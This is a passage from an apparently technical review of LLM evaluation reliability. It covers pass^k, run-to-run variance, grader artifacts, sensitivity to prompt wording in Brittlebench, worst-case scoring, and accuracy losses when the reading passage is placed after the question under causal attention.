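averaged over the tasks. If an agent solves a task in 8 of 10 runs, there are 45 ways to pick two of the runs. Both succeed in 28 of these pairs and both fail in one, so pass^2 is 62% and pass@2 is 98%.

A high success rate on single tries can still give a low pass^*k*. At 90% per independent try, all eight tries succeed only 43% of the time. Likewise, if a model has an independent 90% chance of answering a question correctly each time, whatever the order of the options, an initially correct answer has only a 48% chance of staying correct through seven further presentations. Retention of 48% after seven reorderings could therefore occur even if order had no effect.

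Tasks differ a lot in difficulty. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single try, 52.9% at least once in five tries, and 15.5% all five times. If every task had had the same 34.4% chance, the agent would have solved about 88% at least once and 0.5% all five times. The agent could solve some tasks reliably and had little or no chance on many others, so luck affected mainly the tasks in between.

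### A coding agent that ran again unchanged

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) reports how much an agent's results varied when the prompts and settings stayed the same. The agent used Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, and each of its 128 tasks was to fix a reported problem in a public software project. It attempted every task four times in each of two separate sessions, succeeding in 103 of 512 runs in the first and 97 in the second. If a developer had reworded the prompt between sessions, they might well have blamed the new wording for the drop of 1.2 percentage points.

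Results on individual tasks varied much more than the total. Over all eight runs, the agent solved 10 tasks every time, 35 some of the time and 83 never. Those 10 are fewer than a quarter of the 45 tasks it solved at least once.

The other 93 tasks contributed no variation, so the standard deviation of a session's score was only 1.0 point, compared with 1.75 from the usual formula, which treats all 512 runs as equally uncertain. Two sessions on these tasks should rarely differ by more than about 3 points by chance, so a larger gap would need another explanation.

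Testers can also mislead themselves by trying several versions and keeping the best. Nguyen made three attempts to improve the agent, each time comparing modified versions with the original on 48 tasks and choosing the one that scored highest. The three chosen versions beat the original by 6.2, 1.0 and 5.2 points. On new tasks, the first two scored 0.35 and 0.39 points below the original. The third was still 4.1 points ahead but narrowly failed the test Nguyen had set in advance. Nguyen estimates that if five versions were no better than the original, the highest scorer among them would still lead it by 2.4 points on average in a trial of this size. Anyone who tries several orderings of a prompt and reports the best one runs the same risk.

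Nguyen also tested four differences in how software assembles the agent's prompts, such as the label it puts on the results of the agent's commands. Three of the four altered at least 85% of the requests the model received. None of the four had a detectable effect on the success rate across four runs on each of 231 tasks, and the largest estimated effect was a loss of 2.1 points. Even so, the 4,620 runs were too few to rule out a loss of up to 5.1 points or a gain of up to 3.5.

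### When the grader causes the shift

Faulty grading, unlike chance, can explain an accuracy that ranges from 25% to 90% on the same large set of questions when only the instructions and labels change. Hua and colleagues tested seven models (four open ones with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two small GPT models and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The multiple-choice templates varied the instructions around each question, the option labels (letters or numbers) and the form in which the model had to answer.

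On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Hua and colleagues graded the open models twice, once by comparing the probabilities of the options and once with a judge model that read the written replies. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, scores from the probability method ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28 (28 percentage points). With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005 (half a point). (Hua and colleagues also give the judge's range as 0.17, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and may be a slip for 0.017.) The ranking of the four open models also varied less between templates with the judge. The average correlation between rankings rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time.

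Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters as the first token can fail, because the model might not have begun its reply with a letter. If it would have started with "The answer is", its choice of C over A would appear only a few tokens later, and the first-token probabilities may be a poor guide to that choice.

Rules that compare words can also mark down correct answers. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the standard rule measures how many words the reply shares with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets half credit when the reference is "50 years". A carefully written rule avoids such errors. For the MATH benchmark, Hua and colleagues used a rule that simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equal, and the ranking of the models was almost as stable as with the judge (0.959 against 0.965).

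They also repeated the comparison with an older model, Llama-2-7B. Switching to the judge cut the standard deviation from 0.141 to 0.018 and raised the average accuracy from 37% to 56%, so the probability method had been marking many correct answers wrong. They criticize earlier studies on these grounds, including Sclar and colleagues' work on formatting.

The same problem could inflate the apparent benefit of prompt repetition. Lavrenko found closer adherence to instructions when the prompt was given twice, and a grader that accepts only one format would count that as better accuracy. This may explain part of some small gains, but it is unlikely to explain the very large gain on Leviathan and colleagues' NameIndex task, where the expected reply is just a name.

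Whether a badly formatted answer is a real failure depends on how people use the model. If a company's software accepts only a single letter, it can't use a correct explanation that omits the letter. A lenient judge measures whether the model found the answer, while a strict rule also measures whether the model gave it in the required form. Researchers who report sensitivity need to state which of these they measured.

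### What human graders found

Hua and colleagues compared their judge's marks with those of three students. For each benchmark, the students each marked one model's replies to 50 questions under all 12 templates as right or wrong, and the majority decided the few cases where they disagreed. The judge's marks closely matched the students' on most benchmarks. They also reported how often a question got the same mark under all 12 templates.

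| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Gemma-2 | 52% |
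| All six | – | 73% |

Hua and colleagues read this as further evidence that templates have minimal impact on whether answers are correct. The figures support that for average accuracy but not for individual answers. On 27% of the questions, and on 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, the model was right under at least one template and wrong under another. Students marked the replies, so a crude automated grader can't be the cause. Some of the variation on NarrativeQA may come from the marking, since the students agreed less often there, but they agreed closely on GPQA Diamond.

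The samples are small, so the figure for GPQA Diamond, which comes from 50 questions, has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and the overall figure has a margin of about 5. The percentages also include questions that the model got wrong every time, so they don't show how many correct answers stayed correct across all 12 templates.

Hua and colleagues put more weight on Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Across all six benchmarks it was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is compatible with the 73% figure because kappa depends on how often pairs of templates agree. If one of the 12 templates gives a different result on a question, 55 of the 66 pairs still agree, but the question no longer counts as consistent. Kappa is the better guide to how often two templates will disagree, while the 73% figure is more useful for judging how many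 questions are vulnerable to at least one of the 12.

Chance might explain some of the remaining changes. Hua and colleagues used temperature 0 and report no repeated runs of the same template, so we can't tell from their data how many results would have changed anyway. Nguyen's coding agent happened to vary on the same share of its tasks, 27%, over eight runs with an unchanged prompt. But that agent took many steps on each task, so small differences had time to grow. For models that write little or no reasoning, Yuan and colleagues found that rounding at temperature 0 changed accuracy on 500 problems by less than a point. Rounding is therefore unlikely to have changed the result on nearly half of the GPQA Diamond questions.

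Gemma-2 was also not simply guessing on those questions. A model that picked one of four options at random each time would get the same result under all 12 templates only about 3% of the time, far below 52%. A more likely explanation is that the model gave one option a clearly higher probability on some questions, but gave two or more options nearly equal probabilities on others, where a new template could change its answer. Resampling the same prompt at temperature 0 would mostly reproduce the same answer even when the probabilities were nearly equal, so a tester who only resampled could mistake such an answer for a stable one.

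## The case that correct answers are not firmly held

A model can give the same answer every time a tester resends a prompt and still change it when the template changes. Under the third explanation, such answers are the main problem. A chemist who knows that air is a mixture will say so however someone phrases the question. If a model gives that answer under one phrasing but not another, its test score depends partly on which phrasing the testers happened to choose, even at temperature 0.

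Two imaginary models both average 80% on a test that asks every question in ten equivalent wordings. Model A answers the same 80% of the questions correctly in all ten wordings and always gets the rest wrong. Model B has an independent 80% chance of being right on every question in every wording, so it answers only 11% of the questions (0.8<sup>10</sup>) correctly in all ten. A user who has checked that an answer is correct can rely on A, but not B, to get the question right again when it is reworded.

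*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao et al., 2024) argues for reporting a model's worst performance across equivalent prompts. According to the summary in *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026), this worst performance is a lower bound on what the model can do and is more informative than the average.

"Worst case" can mean two things here. Let *y<sub>ij</sub>* be 1 if the model gets question *i* right in wording *j* and 0 if it doesn't, with *n* questions in all. The score in the worst single wording is

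min<sub>*j*</sub> (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *y<sub>ij</sub>*,

and the share of questions that the model gets right in every wording is

(1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> min<sub>*j*</sub> *y<sub>ij</sub>*.

The share of questions a model gets right in every wording can never be higher than its worst score on any single wording, and is often much lower. If a model scores 80% in each of three wordings but misses a different fifth of the questions each time, it gets only 40% right in all three.

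Consistency is a limited measure of quality, because model A is just as consistent when it is wrong. Users can't detect those errors from its behaviour, even by rephrasing the question. Model B's errors are easier to deal with because its answers vary with the wording. That disagreement shows users that an answer may be wrong, and a majority vote over several answers would usually be right.

### From formatting gaps to Brittlebench

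Sclar and colleagues changed formatting details such as capital letters, spaces and separators in prompts, and found that accuracy on the same task differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Mizrahi and colleagues analyzed 6.5 million test instances and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed how the models ranked. As the previous section described, Hua and colleagues blame faulty grading for much of this early evidence.

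Brittlebench, from researchers at Meta and two universities, extends such tests to more kinds of change and to stronger models. Romanou and colleagues sort the changes into four kinds:

- word-level changes, such as typos, extra spaces, and split or merged words
- padding, which puts spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt
- added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase
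- paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote

They tested GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature 0, and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. For each kind of change, they took the variant that lowered the model's score most on each of six multiple-choice benchmarks, then averaged the six drops. The table gives these averages in percentage points for five of the eight models.

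| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes hurt every model by a similar amount, whatever its size. Padding seriously hurt only open models, especially the smaller ones. Some of that effect may come from grading, since the prompts asked for just a letter.

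Paraphrases come closest to asking one question in several equivalent wordings, and they lowered accuracy the least. For every model except GPT-5, the worst paraphrase lowered accuracy by less than 1.2 points on average. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models may cope well with free rewording, or that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language. A small drop in average accuracy also doesn't mean that the models got the same questions right each time.

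These figures show the drop for the worst variant, and a typical variant lowers accuracy less. In a separate test of Claude Opus 4.5, three of the most damaging word-level changes lowered accuracy by 2.79 points on average, less than half the 6.5 points in the table. When the model reasoned step by step, the loss was still 2.38 points.

Changing the prompt can also change which model looks best. A single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure includes swaps between nearly tied models, which could happen by chance because Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once. The correlation between the rankings before and after the change is more informative. It falls from 1 to 0.94 when two neighbours among six models trade places. Putting quotation marks or line breaks around a prompt without worked examples lowered the average correlation to between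 0.63 and 0.67, about what would result if the top model fell to fourth place. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation lowered it only to between 0.87 and 0.91.

### How much of the variation comes from the wording

Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variance in a model's right and wrong results comes from the wording. They split the variance into the same two terms as Miller does for repeated runs, but use variants of the prompt instead of runs. The first term is large when some questions are reliably easy for the model and others reliably hard. The second is large when the model answers the same question correctly with some variants and incorrectly with others. The brittleness score, which is the second term divided by the total, was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones.

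These shares are easier to interpret as disagreements. For a model with average accuracy *a* and brittleness score *b*, the chance that two randomly chosen variants of a question give different results is about

2*b* × *a*(1 − *a*).

That is about 6% of questions when accuracy is 85% and the score is 0.25, and 24% when accuracy is 60% and the score is 0.5.

A high score can come from guessing rather than from knowledge the model uses inconsistently. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 25% chance of being right on every question, so nearly all of its variance falls into the second term and its score is close to 1. On GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, the second term accounted for more than half of the variance across the tested models. Romanou and colleagues take this as a sign that many models are now similarly competent on GPQA and differ mainly in robustness,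 but guessing by the weaker models could produce the same result.

Chance also inflates the score, so Romanou and colleagues, who ran each condition once, describe their figures as upper bounds. But chance can't easily explain the drop in accuracy, since it should correct about as many answers as it spoils.

One possible reason accuracy falls when questions are reworded is that models have seen the test questions in training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that changes to the surface form of MMLU questions lowered the accuracy of six models by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. The paper attributes this to familiarity with the original wording. If so, the usual score is too high, because a model won't have that advantage with a user's own questions. Brittlebench supports this explanation only in part, because familiarity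 should make paraphrasing lower accuracy too, and it did so very little for seven of the eight models tested. The two studies used different models and different rewordings, so both results may be right.

### When a new wording changes the question

A changed answer is not evidence of poor robustness if the question's meaning has changed too. Romanou and colleagues therefore checked that each variant kept the same correct answer and all the information needed to reach it. A judge model examined 100 examples for each pairing of a benchmark and a kind of change. For the riskiest changes, such as typos and deleted words, three experts also labelled 35 examples per pairing. Overall, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information.

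That answers the objection about meaning, but not the one about difficulty. People also find a sentence harder to read when words run together, and a typo can split a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens. In tests on Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the number of typos rose, as it would if typos made the questions harder. The word-level results are useful to anyone whose users type carelessly, but they are weaker evidence that the model's correct answers were not firmly held.

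Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, tested general models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 and medical models such as BioBERT and ClinicalBERT on reworded questions from MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. Software found the medical terms in each question and replaced them with synonyms, for example "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath". A second procedure changed the sentence structure. Both used measures of text similarity to choose versions close to the original.

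Alkaeed found that the models mostly handled synonyms and simple paraphrases but often failed when the sentence structure changed or the prompt contained misleading context. The medical models were no safer than the general ones. One question was about a 72-year-old smoker with a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. A model correctly chose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease for the original question and again after synonym replacement, although the second time it did not label its answer as instructed. When the sentences were restructured, it chose pulmonary edema, a buildup of fluid in the lungs.

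Alkaeed suggests that the new structure disrupted the model's attention, so it gave the wrong weight to symptoms such as increased sputum. One pair of replies can't establish that, since the model may have been close to undecided between the two diagnoses. Some of the replacements also weren't equivalent. The paper substitutes "stethoscope" for "auscultation", which means listening to the body with a stethoscope. Misleading context isn't a neutral rewording either, because it adds false information. GPT-3.5 and BioBERT are also far older than the models hospitals could use today, so the study is better evidence about how to test medical systems than about how current ones perform.

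### Easy questions that models must always get right

The benchmark *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 prompts, some with images, that most people find easy. One prompt shows several coffee mugs, and the model has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on each of four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers.

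The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and they solved every family at least once. But on average they passed only 85.8% of the families (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% of families. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

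Some of this drop is expected, since getting 16 answers right is harder than getting one right. If each answer independently had a 97.8% chance of being correct, Astra would pass only 70% of the families. It passed 92.4%, so its errors were concentrated in a few families. At 97.8% accuracy, a family of 16 answers contains 0.35 errors on average. Since only 7.6% of the families contained any errors, those families averaged about 4.6 wrong answers out of 16.

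The combined score doesn't show whether repeated tries or variants caused the failures. A family with four or five errors could contain one variant that the model nearly always gets wrong, or four prompts that it gets wrong about a quarter of the time.

Astra's average chance of getting a prompt right four times in a row must be between 92.4% and 97.8%. It can't exceed the 97.8% chance of getting a prompt right once, and it can't be below the 92.4% pass rate for families, because passing a family requires four correct answers to every prompt in it. Repeated tries could therefore account for all of the 5.4-point drop or almost none of it. A tester could separate the two effects by comparing the share of single prompts that the model gets right four times in a row with the share of families it passes.

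The variants in this benchmark also differ from those in Brittlebench. According to Faisal, they change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the underlying logic, so the correct answer may change. A model that counts four mugs correctly and then miscounts five is unreliable at counting, which is slightly different from changing a correct answer to the same question. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers, so the results are better evidence of how models read images than of how they respond to rewording.

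Kelly and colleagues selected questions that earlier models had sometimes got wrong, so 85.8% isn't an estimate for easy questions in general. They tried each candidate question four times on each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. A question would pass this filter 18% of the time if each answer had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and 99% of the time if that chance were 20%. Troublesome questions are therefore far more common in the benchmark than in normal use. The filter used older models, though, so it doesn't explain why newer ones still fail on these questions.

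### How consistent people are

People don't always give the same answer either. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at *Humanity's First Exam*, below the five best models. The question selection favoured people, since at least three of four raters had to get each original question right and at least one model had to get it wrong. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance of getting each answer right, they would get 16 in a row only 21% of the time. Human errors probably cluster too, which would make the real figure higher.

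*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested human consistency more directly. The researchers gave 70 people everyday reasoning problems, such as where Chicago is in relation to Ali if Ali faces the city and then turns right. Later in the session, each person retried the problems they had got wrong. Their second answers were moderately consistent with their first, and more so for some kinds of problem than for others. This shows how stable people's mistakes are, but not how often people abandon a correct answer when someone rewords the question, which would be the fairer comparison with the models.

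This objection weakens the claim that a system which really knows something never wavers, since people would know little by that standard. It is less reassuring to someone who plans to rely on a model. Ten clerks in an office have different weak spots, so one may catch what another misses. If the office replaces all ten with one model, wording that causes an error in one case will tend to cause it in every similar case.

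### When the worst case is the right measure

Like retention, a worst-case score can only fall or stay the same as testers add variants. Suppose ten wordings are equally good, and run-to-run chance gives each score a standard error of 1 point. The lowest of the ten will still be about 1.5 points below the average. Testers can also lower the score by making the variants harsher. When Romanou and colleagues applied two kinds of change at once to Qwen3-8B on MMLU, accuracy fell by as much as 45%. So a worst-case score means little unless the tester states the number and kind of variants and compares the score with the lowest from the same number of runs of the unchanged prompt.

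Picking the worst variant probably has only a small effect on the Brittlebench scores. The paraphrase scores are also the worst of several, and for most models they were within a point of the original. Word-level changes lowered scores by 6 to 9 points, which is too much for picking the worst variant to explain.

The worst wording of a prompt may be one that nobody uses. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies a principle from traditional software engineering, that reliability is always relative to particular users and conditions. Zhao separates testing to find faults from testing to measure reliability. Strange variants are good for finding faults. A test built from typical requests may find fewer unknown faults, but it gives better evidence of how the model will perform in its intended use.

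For a user who sends ordinary requests, the relevant accuracy is a weighted average, Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w<sub>j</sub>a<sub>j</sub>*, where *w<sub>j</sub>* is the share of requests that arrive in form *j* and *a<sub>j</sub>* is the accuracy on them. Suppose an insurer's model correctly sorts 80% of claims in their usual form, but only 60% of those with quotation marks around the text. If 2% of claims arrive with quotation marks, overall accuracy falls by 0.4 points, which the insurer would hardly notice, even though the worst-case score is 20 points below the usual one.

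The worst case matters much more when someone can choose the wording. A claimant who learns that quotation marks cause the model to make errors can add them every time, and then 60% is the relevant figure. High average accuracy can also mislead when tasks have many steps. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on single answers can still fail most such tasks. At 97% accuracy per step, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, a model fails more than half of tasks with 23 or more steps.

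Consistency can also matter for its own sake. If two customers describe the same accident in different words, the insurer should treat them alike. Suppose a model must accept or reject each claim. Model A would always give both customers the same decision, even when it was wrong. Model B, with its independent 80% chance of being right each time, would accept one claim and reject the other in 32% of such pairs.

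## Why the order of a prompt matters

Moving text from one end of a prompt to the other can lower a model's accuracy far more than rewording the prompt. In the Brittlebench tests, the worst paraphrase lowered accuracy by about a point or less for most models. When Ok and Lee moved a reading passage from before a question to after it, accuracy fell by an average of 14.7 points. They set out to test whether causal attention explains the drop.

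### A passage before or after the question

Ok and Lee tested 21 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used four benchmarks of four-option questions: LogiQA (logic problems from a Chinese civil service examination), SciQ (science), and RACE-M and RACE-H (English examinations for Chinese middle and high schools). Each question came with a passage to read. One prompt gave the passage, the question and then the options. The other moved the passage to the end.

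Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last. All 21 models did worse with the passage last, by 10.0 to 18.6 points, across nearly 6,600 questions. The difference is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

Accuracy fell by about 25 points on RACE-M and 21 on RACE-H, but only 6 on LogiQA and 7 on SciQ. Ok and Lee attribute this to length, since the RACE passages are several times longer. But accuracy also had less room to fall on the other two benchmarks. The models averaged only 39% on LogiQA even in the better order, and they often answered SciQ questions correctly without the passage.

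### Unfamiliar formats and forgotten options

Ok and Lee compared three possible causes: the passage-last format might be rare in the models' training data, the models might lose information about the options while processing the passage, or causal attention might keep them from relating the options to the passage.

Unfamiliarity with passage-last prompts doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap. Passage-first prompts are common in instruction training, so if unfamiliarity were the cause, that training should widen the gap. Ok and Lee compared nine base models with their instruction-trained versions and found almost the same gap, 14.7 points against 14.1. They also put up to five solved passage-last examples at the start of the prompt. Five examples raised accuracy from 54.5% to 57.6%, still far below the 69.3% for passage-first prompts.

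These tests make it unlikely that unfamiliarity is the main cause, but they don't rule it out. Both versions of a model share the same original training, which may already have favoured passages that come first. A few models also gained much more than the average from the examples, and Qwen3-0.6B gained 11 points.

To test whether the models forgot the options, Ok and Lee asked them to repeat each one word for word. The models succeeded 94.7% of the time when the passage came last and 93.5% when it came first, so they could still recall the options in either order.

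Causal attention explains less well why moving the passage to the end lowered scores by 22.4 points when the correct answer was A, but only 9.9 when it was D. Ok and Lee point out that D is closest to the passage, but when the passage comes last, the state at D can't use it any more than the state at A can. A model that tends to choose the last option when it can't use the passage would produce the same pattern.

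### What the formal argument proves

Suppose the question is why Lena took the bus, and option A is "Her car had broken down". If the passage comes last, the model computes the states for option A before it processes the passage, so those states are the same whether the passage describes a broken car or a cheap ticket.

Ok and Lee put this in terms of information theory. Write *C* for the passage (the context), *Q* for the question and *O* for the options. Under causal attention, the state at position *t* is a function of the tokens up to that position:

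*h<sub>t</sub>* = *f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>t</sub>*).

With the passage last, the options' states are therefore *h<sub>O</sub>* = *f*(*Q*, *O*), and

*I*(*h<sub>O</sub>*; *C* | *Q*, *O*) = 0.

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the options' states and the passage, or how much someone who already knows the question and options could learn about the passage from those states. It is zero, however large or well trained the model is. When the passage comes first, *h<sub>O</sub>* = *f*(*C*, *Q*, *O*), so the mutual information can be greater than zero.

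The final token can draw on the whole prompt in either order but, as with repeated prompts, it matters how much the model has already computed at earlier tokens. With the passage first, the states at "Her car had broken down" can already reflect that the passage supports this option. With the passage last, the model has to do much of the comparison at the final position, within its fixed number of layers. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, a 2026 paper on how information moves through such models, describes another problem found in earlier work, in which causal attention can make the final token's states nearly identical for certain inputs that differ.

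The argument proves where the information can't be, but not that accuracy must fall. Ok and Lee concede in an appendix that an ideal final step could make up for processing the options without the passage. Their argument also leaves out another route. When the passage comes last, its tokens can draw on the options, so the state at "broken down" in the passage could encode the match with option A. Experiments are needed to show whether models use this route well.

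### Models that don't read only from left to right

If causal attention causes the gap, models without that restriction should do equally well in both orders. Ok and Lee first compared their 21 models with encoder-only models such as BERT, in which every token can draw on every other. The average gap for these models was only 0.02 points. But they scored just 21% to 24%, no better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that can't do the task in either order won't show a gap whatever kind of attention it uses, so this comparison is no evidence for the explanation.

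Flan-T5 is a better control because it processes the whole prompt without the causal restriction but still writes its answer from left to right. Its accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points across four sizes when the passage came last. On RACE-H, the largest version scored 86.7% with the passage first and 84.7% with it last, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 87.7% to 64.7%.

Dream, a diffusion language model, also does well in both orders. A diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes, instead of writing from left to right. According to Ok and Lee, Dream's tokens can draw on tokens both before and after them within a block. The 7-billion-parameter base version scored 77.6% with the passage first, 78.0% with it last and 61.6% without it. The passage raised the score by about 16 points in either position.

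FalconMamba, by contrast, is a recurrent model, which processes text from left to right but has no attention mechanism. Its two versions lost 18.2 and 18.7 points when the passage came last, slightly more than most of the models with attention. The problem therefore seems to come from left-to-right processing in general. This result also conflicts with the memory argument by Arora and colleagues, which implies that a recurrent model should do better when the question comes before the passage.

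These models differ in training as well as design, so no single comparison is decisive. But every left-to-right model that scored well above chance lost at least 10 points on average, while Flan-T5 and Dream never lost more than 4.

### Changing what the options can draw on

Ok and Lee also changed attention within the same models, so differences in training cannot explain the result. In the passage-first prompt, they blocked the option tokens from attending to the passage and left all other attention unchanged. Accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%.

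The explanation can't account for the whole fall, because the options can't draw on the passage in the passage-last prompt either, yet accuracy there was 54.5%. Blocking must do some other damage, perhaps because the models were never trained with attention blocked in this way. Averages by model family, calculated from Ok and Lee's results for each model, show where the damage occurred.

| Family | Loss when the passage comes last | Loss from blocking | Gain from transplanted states | Gain from repeated options |
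|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (6 models) | 13 points | 13 | −1 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 (4 models) | 14 points | 11 | 7 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 and 3 (11 models) | 16 points | 40 | 9 | 7 |
| All 21 | 15 points | 27 | 6 | 8 |

For Llama and Gemma, blocking cost about as much accuracy as moving the passage did, which is what the explanation predicts. Several Qwen models fell to about chance, even on SciQ questions that they had answered with over 97% accuracy. Blocking apparently broke these models in some more general way. (The main text of the paper gives all three families similar losses of 25 to 28 points, which doesn't match the results for individual models.)

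In the opposite test, Ok and Lee tried to recover the accuracy lost by putting the passage last. They ran each question in both orders and, in the middle and later layers only, replaced the options' states in the passage-last run with those from the passage-first run. Average accuracy rose by 6.0 points. Qwen3-4B gained 16.6 points, most of the 18.1 it had lost. But the six Llama models changed by between −5.6 and +1.5 points, so their results don't support the explanation. The Llama models may have been less able to use the replacement states, which came from different positions in a different prompt.

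Repeating the options after the passage gave more consistent results. The model can use the passage when it processes the second copy of the options. The change needs no access to the model's internals, and it improved all 21 models, by 8.2 points on average, closing more than half of the gap. Leviathan and colleagues similarly found that repeating a prompt helped more when the options came before the question.

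Ok and Lee also asked the models to think step by step, which should help because the reasoning tokens can use the whole prompt. The gap shrank from 14.7 points to 7.5 because accuracy fell more with the passage first (from 69.3% to 58.1%) than with the passage last (from 54.5% to 50.6%). The grading also changed, from comparing the probabilities of the letters to reading the answer from the text, and Ok and Lee warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly.

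Their test of Gemini 3 Flash Preview is easier to interpret because they read its answers from the text both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Without reasoning, Gemini scored 87.4% with the passage first and 75.5% with the passage last, a gap of 11.8 points. With reasoning, the scores were 92.9% and 90.9%, a gap of 2.0 points. The 11.8-point gap also shows that the effect doesn't depend on grading by probabilities.

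The 21 open models did about as well with the passage last as with no passage, which Ok and Lee take to mean that a passage placed last is effectively inaccessible. Gemini is also an exception here, because it used the late passage, though less well than the early one. It scored 66.4% without the passage, and adding the passage raised its score by 21 points when the passage came first and 9 when it came last.

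The same holds for questions without answer options. Ok and Lee gave ten of the models questions about short texts from the SQuAD 2.0 dataset and graded each reply by how many words it shared with the reference answer. The average score was 61.2 out of 100 with the text first, 49.5 with the question first and 17.3 with no text. When they added four irrelevant texts, as an imperfect search engine might, the average was 39.9 with the texts first and 24.7 with the question first. Some of these differences may reflect how the models phrased their replies. With the irrelevant texts added and all the texts placed before the question, Qwen2.5-7B scored less than half as much as the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at finding answers.

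### Preferences for letters and positions

Answers also change when there is no passage and a tester only shuffles the options. Causal attention treats the options unequally here too, since the last can draw on the first but not vice versa. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because models with causal attention don't tend to favour the same positions.

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models, all with causal attention. In one experiment they moved the correct answer of every MMLU question to the same letter. The table gives the accuracy of three of the models.

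| Model | Original order | Correct answer always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

Llama 30B did best when the correct answer was A, and Falcon did best when it was D. Llama models of different sizes also showed no common pattern, even though they had the same training data. Zheng and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes, including the training data, its order and the size of the model.

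A model that prefers answer A could be favoring the letter or the first position. To find out which, Zheng and colleagues measured GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy separately on MMLU questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, then took the standard deviation of the four accuracies. A model with no preference would have a standard deviation near 0, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's was 5.5 percentage points. It was 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, so that B might label the first option. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and asked for the text of the answer, so most of this model's preference was for letters.

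For some other models, including Llama 30B, a clear preference remained without the letters, which suggests that it came from the options' position. Removing the letters also changed the grading, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate their effect. *Look at the Text* (2024) objects that this line of research examined only the first token of the reply, and argues that instruction-trained models are more robust than such tests suggest.

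Changing the labels on answer options can change a model's accuracy even when the order stays fixed. Yang, Jian and Li (2025), in *Option Symbol Matters*, replaced A, B, C and D with other labels, such as Roman numerals. The best and worst labels differed by about 10 points of accuracy on average. For Mistral-7B on RACE-M, accuracy was 80.4% with letters and 54.5% with Roman numerals. The options were in the same positions both times, so the difference is unlikely to come from a limit on what text the model can use when it processes each option.

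Zheng and colleagues model the preference as a separate factor:

*P*(letter *i*) ∝ *P*<sub>prior</sub>(letter *i*) × *P*<sub>content</sub>(option at *i*).

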